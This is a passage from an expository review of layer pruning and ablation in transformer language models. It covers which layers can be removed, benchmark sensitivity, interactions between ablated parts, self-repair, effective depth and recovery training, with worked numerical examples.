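Both vectors come from the last token of a text, the only one whose stream can depend on the whole text. If a block turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), their dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the fraction is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is about 0.09. Vectors at right angles have a distance of 0.5. The formula ignores length, so a block that doubled every value would have a distance of zero, even though deleting it would halve the stream relative to what later layers add.

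In most of the seven models, the smallest distances were between deep layers. The final layer was an exception because it changed the stream a great deal. Gromov and colleagues therefore also tried the simpler rule of keeping the final layer and deleting the n layers just before it. Without healing, this did much worse than choosing by angle, but after healing the two methods were nearly equal.

### What each test registers

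Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four possible answers per question, stayed almost flat as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to about 25%, the level of guessing. The Llama-2 models reached this drop after losing about 45–55% of their layers, Mistral 7B after 35%, Phi-2 after 25% and the Qwen models after 20%. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, so it could lose roughly 40 before its accuracy collapsed. Healing delayed the drop only slightly.

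Other tests of Llama-2-70B gave a different picture.

| Test | Task | Effect of removing more layers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers | Little change, then collapse |
| MMLU with written reasoning | Write out the reasoning, then answer | Little change over a wide range |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a text | Worse from the start |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems in several steps | Worse from the start |
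| Next-token loss after healing | Predict ordinary web text | Slow, steady rise |

The loss rises smoothly only after healing. Without it, the loss also jumps, at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapses.

Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store knowledge, while the deep ones do more complicated computations, such as mathematical reasoning. They also considered whether the deep layers might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before answering. They took the stable result for MMLU with written reasoning as evidence against this. That evidence is weak because the intact model scored only about 43% on this version, compared with 69% on the ordinary one, so it had much less accuracy to lose.

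Part of the contrast comes from the metrics. MMLU accuracy depends only on which option the model scores highest. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and deleting layers changes these to 0.4 and 0.2, the model still answers correctly, but its loss, −ln p, rises from 0.36 to 0.92. In problems with several steps, errors compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes eight steps without error about 85% of the time. If per-step accuracy drops to 90%, that figure falls to 43%.

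Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two of these compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, and by those measures only the earliest layers mattered. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered the score substantially. Answer probabilities alone are therefore not a reliable guide to what a layer contributes.

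Scores on written answers can also mislead, because a damaged model may still be able to find an answer but fail to express it. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, checked for this after removing single layers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Removing certain layers sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and a programming test, while news summaries mostly stayed as good as before. Some deletions made the text repetitive. Without layer 24, Mistral gave a valid answer and then rambled on. But the text from Qwen and Llama remained fluent near their sharpest drops in score.

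To test arithmetic separately from writing out the steps, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Llama still did much worse without certain layers near its middle, so it had lost some ability to calculate. Further training only partly restored reasoning.

These results are also evidence against a simple division in which shallow layers hold knowledge and deep layers do the reasoning. Arithmetic depended on layers near the middle in Llama and on deeper layers in Qwen. In Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found large drops on GSM8K after removing layers as far apart as 6, 23 and 35. Removing any one of certain heads in layer 35, the last layer, lowered accuracy by about 60 points.

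### Why single-layer results do not add up

Many layers look dispensable when removed one at a time. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that for 21 of the 31 layers tested in Llama-2-7B, removing that layer alone raised perplexity by less than 0.5. This does not show that the model could lose all 21 together.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured how the effects of removing layers combine. They grouped the layers of four models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-14B, mostly in pairs. They then removed every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model), producing about 53,000 damaged models. Removing any one of a few groups, usually the first ones, more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, removing two nearby groups together raised the loss by more than the sum of the two separate increases. This excess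 faded with distance between the groups, over roughly three to six layers. Meyes and colleagues found the same kind of excess for pairs of units.

Removing an unbroken block of layers is damaging because it takes out many close neighbours. When Su and colleagues removed four or more groups of layers, the best choice always consisted of two or three separate runs. Removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18–588% higher. The excess remained when they replaced each deleted layer with its average contribution, so it came from lost computation and not merely from a shift in the residual stream's average.

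A simple repair reversed this advice. For each run of deleted layers, Su and colleagues fitted a matrix that approximates the run's combined effect and built it into the layer before the gap, without further training. One matrix can make up for part of what neighbouring layers did together. With this repair, the best choice was to remove a single block or a block plus one more run. Gromov and colleagues' practice of removing one block therefore makes more sense if some form of repair follows.

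Even with the best choice of layers, removing 8 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity from 13.7 to at least 33.6 without repair and to at least 22.2 with it. The test texts were short and few, but these increases are large, and a quarter of the layers is well below the share at which MMLU accuracy collapsed in Llama-2.

The angle between a block's input and output is also an imperfect guide to which block to remove. When blocks were removed using a very similar criterion, the repaired model's perplexity was 11–189% above the best achievable. On Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model that combines two kinds of attention, the criterion selected the first layers. When Su and colleagues instead chose layers by testing the repaired model at each step, perplexity was less than half as high.

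### What the late layers still do

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked inside the network to see which later computations depend on a deleted layer. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K. They ran each problem once and recorded the residual stream h. Then they ran it again while skipping layer s, so that layer s + 1 received the input meant for layer s. For every later layer ℓ, they compared the contributions in the two runs:

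change = ‖(h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ) − (h̄_{ℓ+1} − h̄_ℓ)‖ ÷ ‖h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ‖.

The bars mark values from the run with the skipped layer. If layer 60 normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) when an earlier layer is skipped, the difference has a length of 1. The original contribution has a length of 5, so the relative change is 0.2. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over all tokens and problems, because a layer might depend on an earlier one only rarely.

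Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the others for the model's predictions. This is possible because a late layer can add its contribution directly to the total that determines the model's prediction, without any other layer using it. In the three-layer example, the direct loss was ten times the knock-on loss.

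A layer's work on one token can reach later tokens through attention. To measure this, Csordás and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment, in which they skipped a layer only up to a random point in the text and measured the effect only after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top, so most of these layers were evidently not producing intermediate results for later tokens to use.

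The logit lens, a technique that reads a prediction from an unfinished stream as though it were the final one, shows what the later layers do instead. From about the middle of the network, these predictions quickly approached the model's actual output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. This fits the MMLU results, because the right answer often still ranks first when the probabilities are somewhat cruder.

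*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that removing any one of the first few layers from Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B, which have 80 layers each, raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, removing a deeper one did more damage, so the paper describes the shallower ones as more redundant. This seems to contradict the MMLU results, which suggest that the late layers are more redundant. But perplexity depends on the exact probability of each next token, which the late layers refine, so removing them is likely to affect perplexity more than MMLU scores.

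### Measuring effective depth

Late layers may only refine a prediction. Researchers call the part of the network that does more than this its effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, estimated it in three ways for the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives their results on GSM8K for the versions trained to follow instructions, as a percentage of all layers.

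| Where effective depth ends | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers begin to reinforce the stream's direction instead of opposing it | 75 | 75 | 69 | 73 |
| The logit-lens prediction has covered half its distance to the final one | 82 | 93 | 88 | 92 |
| The five likeliest tokens begin to overlap with the final five (above 0.3) | 86 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

By the measure in the top row, the share hardly depends on model size, so a larger model has more layers of both kinds. Hu and colleagues also found no clear increase either in models trained to reason at length or on harder problems. They infer that such models reason better because they write longer chains of steps, not because they compute more deeply for each token. Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models used more layers on questions with more steps.

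The three measures differ too much for effective depth to serve as a count of useful layers. For the 32B model, 27% of the layers lie beyond the limit by one measure and only 5% by another. For a 1.5B reasoning model, the measure in the middle row gave 75% on HellaSwag and 7% on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The logit lens also decodes every layer as if it used the final layer's format, so a low overlap may mean that the information is in another form rather than missing.

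### Does training leave the late layers underused?

One explanation for the weak late layers is pre-layer normalisation, which most language models use to rescale each block's input. It makes the blocks' outputs start out about the same size at any depth, while the stream they are added to keeps growing. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream so far. Ignoring the original input, the stream has length √k after k layers, so the fifth layer's contribution is half as long as the stream it joins, and the 65th layer's is only an eighth as long. A model could compensate by learning larger weights in its late layers, but training usually penalises large weights.

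If this or some other feature of training is responsible, changing it should make the late layers matter more. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested models that started shallow and gained layers during training. At intervals, they inserted four new layers, copied from existing ones, in the middle of the model, and the copies then trained separately from the originals. They compared the largest model, which had 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, with one of the same design trained at full depth from the start.

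The model trained with the better of two growing methods had the same loss as the ordinary model, 1.96, but scored 18.6% on mathematical word problems, compared with the ordinary model's 13.8%. Skipping late layers hurt the grown models more than the ordinary one. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. This is good evidence that ordinary training leaves late layers underused, since the same architecture can use them better without predicting text worse.

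It is less clear that the growing stream is the cause. Wenfang Sun and colleagues had proposed shrinking each block's normalised input more and more with depth as a remedy. This did not help in Kapl and colleagues' experiments, where the modified model reached its best accuracy even earlier than the ordinary model. Other changes to normalisation have done better. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes a design in which removing a layer consistently raised the loss more than in a comparable model with ordinary pre-layer normalisation.

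The training objective may also contribute. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, and the models that did not have to predict the text of the question used more of their layers on the answer. A model trained on ordinary text has to assign probabilities to many unpredictable words, and refining those probabilities may occupy layers that the model could otherwise use for calculation.

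In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, training ten architectures with about 400 million parameters each, in several shapes from wide and shallow to narrow and deep. The table compares the ordinary design with two that change the residual connections. HC keeps several residual streams and mixes them between layers. Full AttnRes gives each layer a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. The last two columns describe pairs of layers in the last three-quarters of the 32-layer models.

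| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Pairs where skipping one layer changes the other's contribution by over 45% | Pairs where swapping the layers changes the loss by over 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-layer normalisation | 2.759 | 2.782 | About 1% | About 8% |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | About 7% | About 35% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | About 16% | About 46% |

At a fixed size, extra depth slightly harmed the ordinary design and helped the other two, whose late layers also depended more on one another. Removing one layer at a time would have missed much of this. On a multiple-choice science test, both HC and the ordinary design needed their first layer, but removing a single later layer usually reduced accuracy only a little. A small drop in accuracy after removing one layer is therefore weak evidence that the extra layers did not help.

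The two explanations are compatible. Ordinary training leaves late layers underused, as the grown models show, but those layers still refine predictions, and certain tasks depend heavily on some of them.

### Newer open-weight models

Results from Llama-2 may not apply to the latest models. Wang and colleagues tested residual designs that they say are related to those in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. These designs can leave different layers underused. In a variant of AttnRes that saves earlier outputs only at intervals, the underused layers were at the start of the network instead of the end. The first eight of 32 layers made almost no use of one another's output and kept rereading the original input.

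Many recent models also have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Two studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive to removing experts. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) reports that layers 30–39 of a large model tolerated the removal much better than the layers before them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) found the most damage in the last layer of OLMoE, a smaller model. Removing the three experts with the most influence on each token from that layer raised the model's loss by 0.214 nats on average, compared with at most 0.061 for the five other layers tested.

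Different methods may explain the disagreement. The OLMoE experiment removed the experts that each token relied on most, while the other study selected experts by magnitude. OLMoE's result also concerns the final layer, which was unusually important in several of the ordinary models too.

The damage was less even across tokens than the average suggests. Removing seven experts from OLMoE's last layer raised the loss on the median token by less than 0.02 nats, but raised it by at least 2.6 nats for the worst-affected 5% of tokens. An increase of that size cuts the probability of the correct token to at most about 7% of its former value. Both studies left the attention blocks and the remaining experts in place, so they give no estimate of how many whole layers a mixture-of-experts model could lose.

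## Testing whether parts are redundant

Removing a single late layer often reduces a network's performance only slightly, and the same is true of many individual units in wide layers. A small drop shows only that the network can perform well without that part while all the others are in place. Another part may do the same job, or later layers may compensate for the loss. To test for these possibilities, researchers have to compare the effect of removing parts together with the effects of removing them separately.

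### Two units, three cases

The usual name for the excess drop that Meyes and colleagues looked for in pairs of units is the interaction:

interaction(i, j) = drop(i and j) − drop(i) − drop(j).

Suppose a network has to recognise cars, and every test picture shows one. Two units each output 1 for every picture, and a later unit outputs "car" if the sum of their outputs is above a threshold. The intact network classifies every picture correctly.

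In the first case, both units detect wheels and the threshold is 0.5. Removing either unit leaves a total of 1, which is still enough, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing both leaves 0, and the network misses every car. In the second case, the threshold is 1.5. Removing either unit leaves too little, so the network misses every car, and removing both can't lower accuracy any further. In the third case, the threshold is 0.5, but one unit detects wheels and the other detects number plates. Every test picture shows both features, so accuracy drops by the same amounts as in the first case.

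| Units detect | Total needed | Drop without one unit | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels, wheels | Above 0.5 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Wheels, wheels | Above 1.5 | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Wheels, number plates | Above 0.5 | 0 | 100 | +100 |

The second case is synergy, because the units work only together. The first and third cases have the same interaction, so a super-additive drop (a joint drop larger than the sum of the single ones) doesn't show whether the units are two copies of one feature or two different features that are each sufficient. A network with two wheel detectors can still detect wheels after losing one, but a network that loses its only wheel detector can't, even though these test pictures don't reveal the loss.

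Comparing the units' activations on more varied pictures can tell the cases apart. If a quarter of the pictures show both wheels and plates, a quarter only wheels, a quarter only plates and a quarter neither, the activations of two wheel detectors have a correlation of 1, while those of a wheel detector and a plate detector have a correlation of 0. The original test pictures can't show this difference because both units are on for all of them.

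The other way is to test on pictures that contain only one of the features, such as cars with their plates hidden. In the third case, removing the wheel detector now lowers the score by 100 points, and removing the plate detector doesn't lower it at all. In the first case, removing either wheel detector still doesn't lower the score.

The interaction also depends on the mix of test pictures. If half show both features, a quarter only wheels and a quarter only plates, each single removal in the third case lowers accuracy by 25 points and the joint removal lowers it by 100. The interaction is then 50 points instead of 100, although the network is the same.

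### Scale and sign

The interaction also depends on what the researcher measures. In the second case, removing one unit lowers the total by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the totals show no interaction at all. The threshold creates it. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) analyses a smooth version of this threshold, where the probability of a "yes" rises gradually with the total:

log-odds of "yes" = β × (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

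With β = 4, the log-odds are 2 with both units, −2 with one and −6 with neither. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 4, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Removing one unit lowers the probability by 76 points, and removing both lowers it by 88, so the interaction is 88 − (2 × 76) = −64 points. A researcher who reports interactions in accuracy should therefore check them on the model's raw scores too.

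A negative interaction can also occur without synergy. A bed detector and a unit that only copies its output form a chain, so removing both does no more damage than removing either one, as in the second case. Papers also use "redundancy" in opposite ways. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate effects, whereas Meyes and colleagues used it for joint effects larger than that sum.

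*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) ruled out a pure chain in GPT-2 small by comparing the effect of removing two parts together with the sum of their separate effects. The model had to complete phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing one early MLP block lowered its preference for correct years by 0.374, and removing only the next block lowered it by 0.517, which adds up to 0.891. Removing both lowered it by 1.107. A pure chain would have given less than the sum, so the second block must partly compensate for the loss of the first.

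### Copies that a network cannot lose

Correlated activations are good evidence that two units carry the same feature, but the network may still need both. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish prunable units, whose removal hardly changes the network's answers, from redundant units, whose outputs are weighted sums of the outputs of other units in the same layer. This is a narrower meaning of "redundant" than being able to do the same job as another unit.

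A unit can be redundant, meaning that other units carry the same information, without being prunable, meaning that it can be removed without affecting the network's output. Suppose a unit outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 1, so the unit contributes 2. A wider network could have two copies of the unit, with weights of 5.5 and −4.5, which together contribute 11 − 9 = 2. Removing the first copy changes the contribution to −9, and removing the second changes it to 11, even though the remaining copy carries the same information. Removing the second copy safely would require changing the first copy's weight to 1. Conversely, a unit that resembles no other is prunable if all its outgoing weights are zero.

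Casper and colleagues then trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the normal size. They measured how prunable the units were by removing them at random until 20% of the network's answers had changed. They also worked out how many independent patterns accounted for 95% of the variation in a layer's outputs, and counted any units beyond that number as redundant.

Wider networks were at least as accurate as narrow ones. In all but two comparisons, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable or redundant units. But the number of other units also grew, so some of the extra width was used. For example, if a layer of 100 units has 20 prunable ones and a layer of 200 has 50, the number of prunable units rises 2.5-fold, but the number of other units still rises from 80 to 150.

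Among AlexNets that differed only in their starting weights, some developed more prunable units and others more redundant ones. Randomly ablating units in a network with more redundant ones would suggest that few could be removed without harm, even if many were copies. Among networks that had memorised random labels, wider ones also developed more redundant units, so having many redundant units doesn't show that a network has learned something general.

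### Self-repair

Later layers can compensate for an ablation immediately, without retraining, even when the network has no copy of the removed part. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, and 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount it adds to the logit of the model's top answer, where a logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is removed and all later layers can react. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

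For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of input. On one prompt, for example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add more to the answer's logit than before. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Both reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

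Ablating a single layer therefore understates its normal contribution when later layers compensate for the loss. If a layer adds 2.0 to the logit and later layers restore 70% of that after it is removed, the logit falls by only 0.6. A layer that adds 1.0 would look more important if later layers restored none of it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined

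self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If replacing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete and irregular. For the same head, it was close to zero on some tokens and larger than the head's direct effect on others, where replacing the head improved the prediction.

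Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. A head that supports the right answer usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter and S falls to S′. For a head with no later parts to react, the result is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

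With a logit of 10, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale made up for 0.19 of the loss, even though no other part of the network now does what the head did. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation replaces around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as only a rough indication. How often S falls depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small model, S fell on 91% of the tokens tested when they used outputs from other text, and on all of them when they used zeros.

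Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. When the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, although nothing has replaced the head. The head's normal contribution was 0.3 if the neuron's response counts as part of the head's effect, and 1.0 if it doesn't. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

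The reason trained models repair themselves is less clear. An early suggestion was dropout, which would train a network to cope with missing parts, but Chinchilla 7B repairs itself and was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, iterative inference, in which each layer reduces the error left in the running prediction. A later head would then do a task that an earlier head had left undone. They concede that some kinds of head don't seem to have a replacement.

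### Whether backups switch on

An ordinary ablation only compares a network with a part present and with it missing, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on after damage from a part that was responding to the signal all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore changed the signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons from their normal value (λ = 1), through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0), to their value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1).

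For most of the later components they examined, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ.

Suppose a is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1.0 in the intact model and 0.5 at the midpoint, so an ordinary ablation would make it look as if a backup had switched on. At λ = 0.5, a straight line gives −0.25, whereas a backup switching on might still give −1.0. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three values of λ and used them to predict the results at half-steps. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in the example.

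This is good evidence against sudden switching on this task. It doesn't show how common such counterweights are in general, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". In their experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The different interventions may explain the gap, since changing a neuron to its value for another statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing a head does.

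### Preventing the repair

A researcher can measure what a part normally contributes by ablating it while keeping the outputs of the parts that would react at their normal values. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues did this in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), using sentences like the one about Mary and John and ablating heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models of different sizes. Two kinds of head can offset the damage. Backup heads add more support for the correct name. Suppressing heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give, lower it less.

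The table shows three of the models. The drops are in the margin, the correct name's logit minus the other name's.

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Drop with all heads free to react | Drop with backups held | Drop with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

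In the smallest model, an ordinary ablation makes the retrieval heads look useless or even slightly harmful. When both kinds of reaction are prevented, the drop is close to the contribution removed. In the largest model, about two-thirds of the loss reaches the output even with the reactions allowed, so an ordinary ablation understates the heads much less. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally remove about 25% of the margin in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so the largest model has less suppression to release.

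The method is not exact. In the middle model, holding both kinds of head fixed causes a drop twice as large as the contribution removed, because it also changes the input to later parts. The results cover only one task.

Heads that suppress the correct name are another reason not to equate interaction with redundancy. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports an interaction of 1.83 logits between these heads and the heads that promote the name. That is 0.75 logits more than the interaction between the promoting heads and their backups, even though the suppressing heads have the opposite effect to the promoting heads.

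### Too many combinations to test

The only complete test for redundancy is to remove every possible combination of parts. Each part is either present or missing, so 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. At a million tests per second, that would take about 40 quadrillion years. Casper and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even to find the largest set of units that can be removed without changing more than a given share of the network's answers. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case.

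Testing every pair of units is feasible, since 100 units form only 4,950 pairs. But testing pairs can miss redundancy entirely. If three units detect wheels and any one of them is enough, removing one or two doesn't change the network's performance, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The network loses the ability to detect wheels only when all three are removed.

For a handful of parts, a complete test is possible. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2. They calculated how much each head improves the result when added to every combination of the others, and split its largest gain into three parts:

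- unique = the smallest gain in any combination
- redundant = the gain when added alone − the smallest gain
- synergistic = the largest gain − the gain when added alone

In the first car example, adding a unit alone gains 100 points, but adding it when the other is present gains nothing, so its contribution is entirely redundant. In the second, adding a unit gains 100 points only when the other is present, so its contribution is entirely synergistic. The third example gives the same result as the first. Even a complete set of ablations therefore can't distinguish two copies of the same unit from two units that detect different features, each sufficient on its own, if the test pictures always contain both features. With more parts, researchers have to sample combinations, so they may miss the one in which adding a part gains the least and overestimate how much of that part's contribution is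 unique.

Another approach, which takes fewer tests, is to restore parts as well as remove them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes connections that are all necessary (AND), connections where any one is enough (OR), and connections whose effects add up (ADDER). Removing one connection from an intact network reveals the AND and ADDER types but can miss OR. Restoring one connection to a damaged network reveals OR and ADDER but can miss AND. In the first car example, putting back one wheel detector restores full accuracy, while in the second it does nothing. Doing both for 100 parts takes about 200 tests. The paper found that OR connections typically link backup paths for the same function, and AND connections link different functions that are all needed.

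If the main parts are already known, a researcher can remove them first and then look for backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task. Removing the three main heads that supply the name lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined.

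To find the backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact model and once without the three main heads. They ranked each head by how much larger its effect was without the main heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the main three, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The ranking depended on which heads were missing, not just on how badly the model was damaged.

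Other methods test a sample of combinations and fit a formula that predicts the rest, assuming that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) does this for the words in a model's input and can handle about 1,000 of them, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. *ProxySPEX* (2025) applies a related method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Interactions accounted for much more of the result in deeper layers, especially those between heads in the same layer, so testing heads separately is probably least reliable there.

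Researchers have not settled how often interactions are large enough to matter. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured them for 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B, and found them too noisy to improve on adding up the neurons' separate effects. But it used only 16 prompts, too few to rule out a moderate pattern. For groups of heads, evidence suggests that interactions do matter. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, a formula with one interaction term, between promoting and suppressing heads, explained 89% of the variation in combinations it had not been fitted to. But the separate and pairwise effects did not fully account for the effect of removing all three groups of heads together, leaving 0.32 logits unexplained with mean ablation and 0.60 with zero ablation.

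## Retraining after ablation and reading the recovery

Unlike self-repair, which happens with the weights unchanged, recovery training changes the weights and can undo much more damage. VGG-19, for example, came back to within 4 points of its original accuracy. Such a recovery could mean either that the information was still in the network and training only had to reconnect it to the output, or that the information was gone and the remaining network learned the function again from the training data.

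In a hypothetical example, a unit outputs 4 for cats and 2 for dogs, and the next layer classifies the animal as a cat when the output is above 3. Ablating an earlier layer lowers the two outputs to 1 and 0.5, so the network labels every cat a dog. The outputs still differ, so lowering the threshold to 0.75 corrects every answer. If the ablation had instead made the output 1 for both animals, no threshold could separate them, and the network would have to relearn the difference from pictures. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, either ablation would reduce accuracy to 50%, and retraining could return it to 100%. A researcher therefore can't tell from the recovered accuracy whether retraining adjusted the threshold or relearned the difference.

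### Signs that the information was still there

A pruned network can recover accuracy without any retraining. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) removed the smallest 80% of the weights from image classifiers. ResNeXt-101's accuracy on ImageNet fell to less than 4.1%. They then corrected the stored batch normalisation statistics without changing any trained weights, and accuracy rose to 78.9%.

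Removing weights makes a layer's outputs vary less from image to image, but batch normalisation still divides them by the larger spread it recorded before the removal. The signal therefore weakens with each layer. If every layer keeps 90% of the variance, 25 layers keep 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. The last layers then receive nearly the same values for every image and give nearly the same answer. Dividing by the correct spread makes the small remaining differences large enough to use again. ResNeXt-101 can't have relearned the task, so most of what it needed must still have been in the surviving weights.

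The same correction works less well when the removal has destroyed information. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) applies it to pruned networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. In one network it reduced the number of badly affected classes from 17 to one, but in other cases it recovered only 44–65% of the loss. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) notes that a channel whose output hardly varies after pruning may contain only noise, which rescaling would amplify.

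Most language models don't store such statistics, so researchers freeze nearly all the weights and train the rest. In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) removed the smallest weights from OPT-2.7B and trained what was left for 1,000 steps. Training only the biases (0.03% of the parameters) or only the normalisation layers (0.01%) lowered perplexity almost as much as training everything. Training only the first or last layer hardly helped. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that the damaged model kept most of its useful features.

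Such a small trainable part can't store much new knowledge, but it can build a new function out of features that are already available. Earlier work trained only the normalisation values of networks with frozen random weights, and those networks reached significant accuracy. A researcher should therefore also train the same small part in a frozen random network, because only the damaged network's advantage over the random one is evidence that learned features survived.

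Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models*, separated rescaling from training. They deleted 9 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-2-7B and inserted a matrix at the gap. At first the matrix only corrected the sizes of the values. For example, if a value averaged 2 before the deleted layers and 6 after them, the matrix multiplied it by 3. They then trained the matrix on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia, with all other weights frozen.

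| LLaMA-2-7B | Perplexity, average of three text collections | Accuracy on nine question tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11.65 | 69.98 |
| Nine layers deleted | 56.10 | 56.52 |
| With rescaling, no training | 30.29 | 59.14 |
| With the matrix trained | 19.58 | 61.71 |

Rescaling alone closed 58% of the gap in perplexity but only 19% of the gap in accuracy. Much of the damage to word prediction therefore came from values of the wrong size. The trained matrix can only rescale and mix what is already in the residual stream, so its further gains also depended on information the earlier layers had computed.

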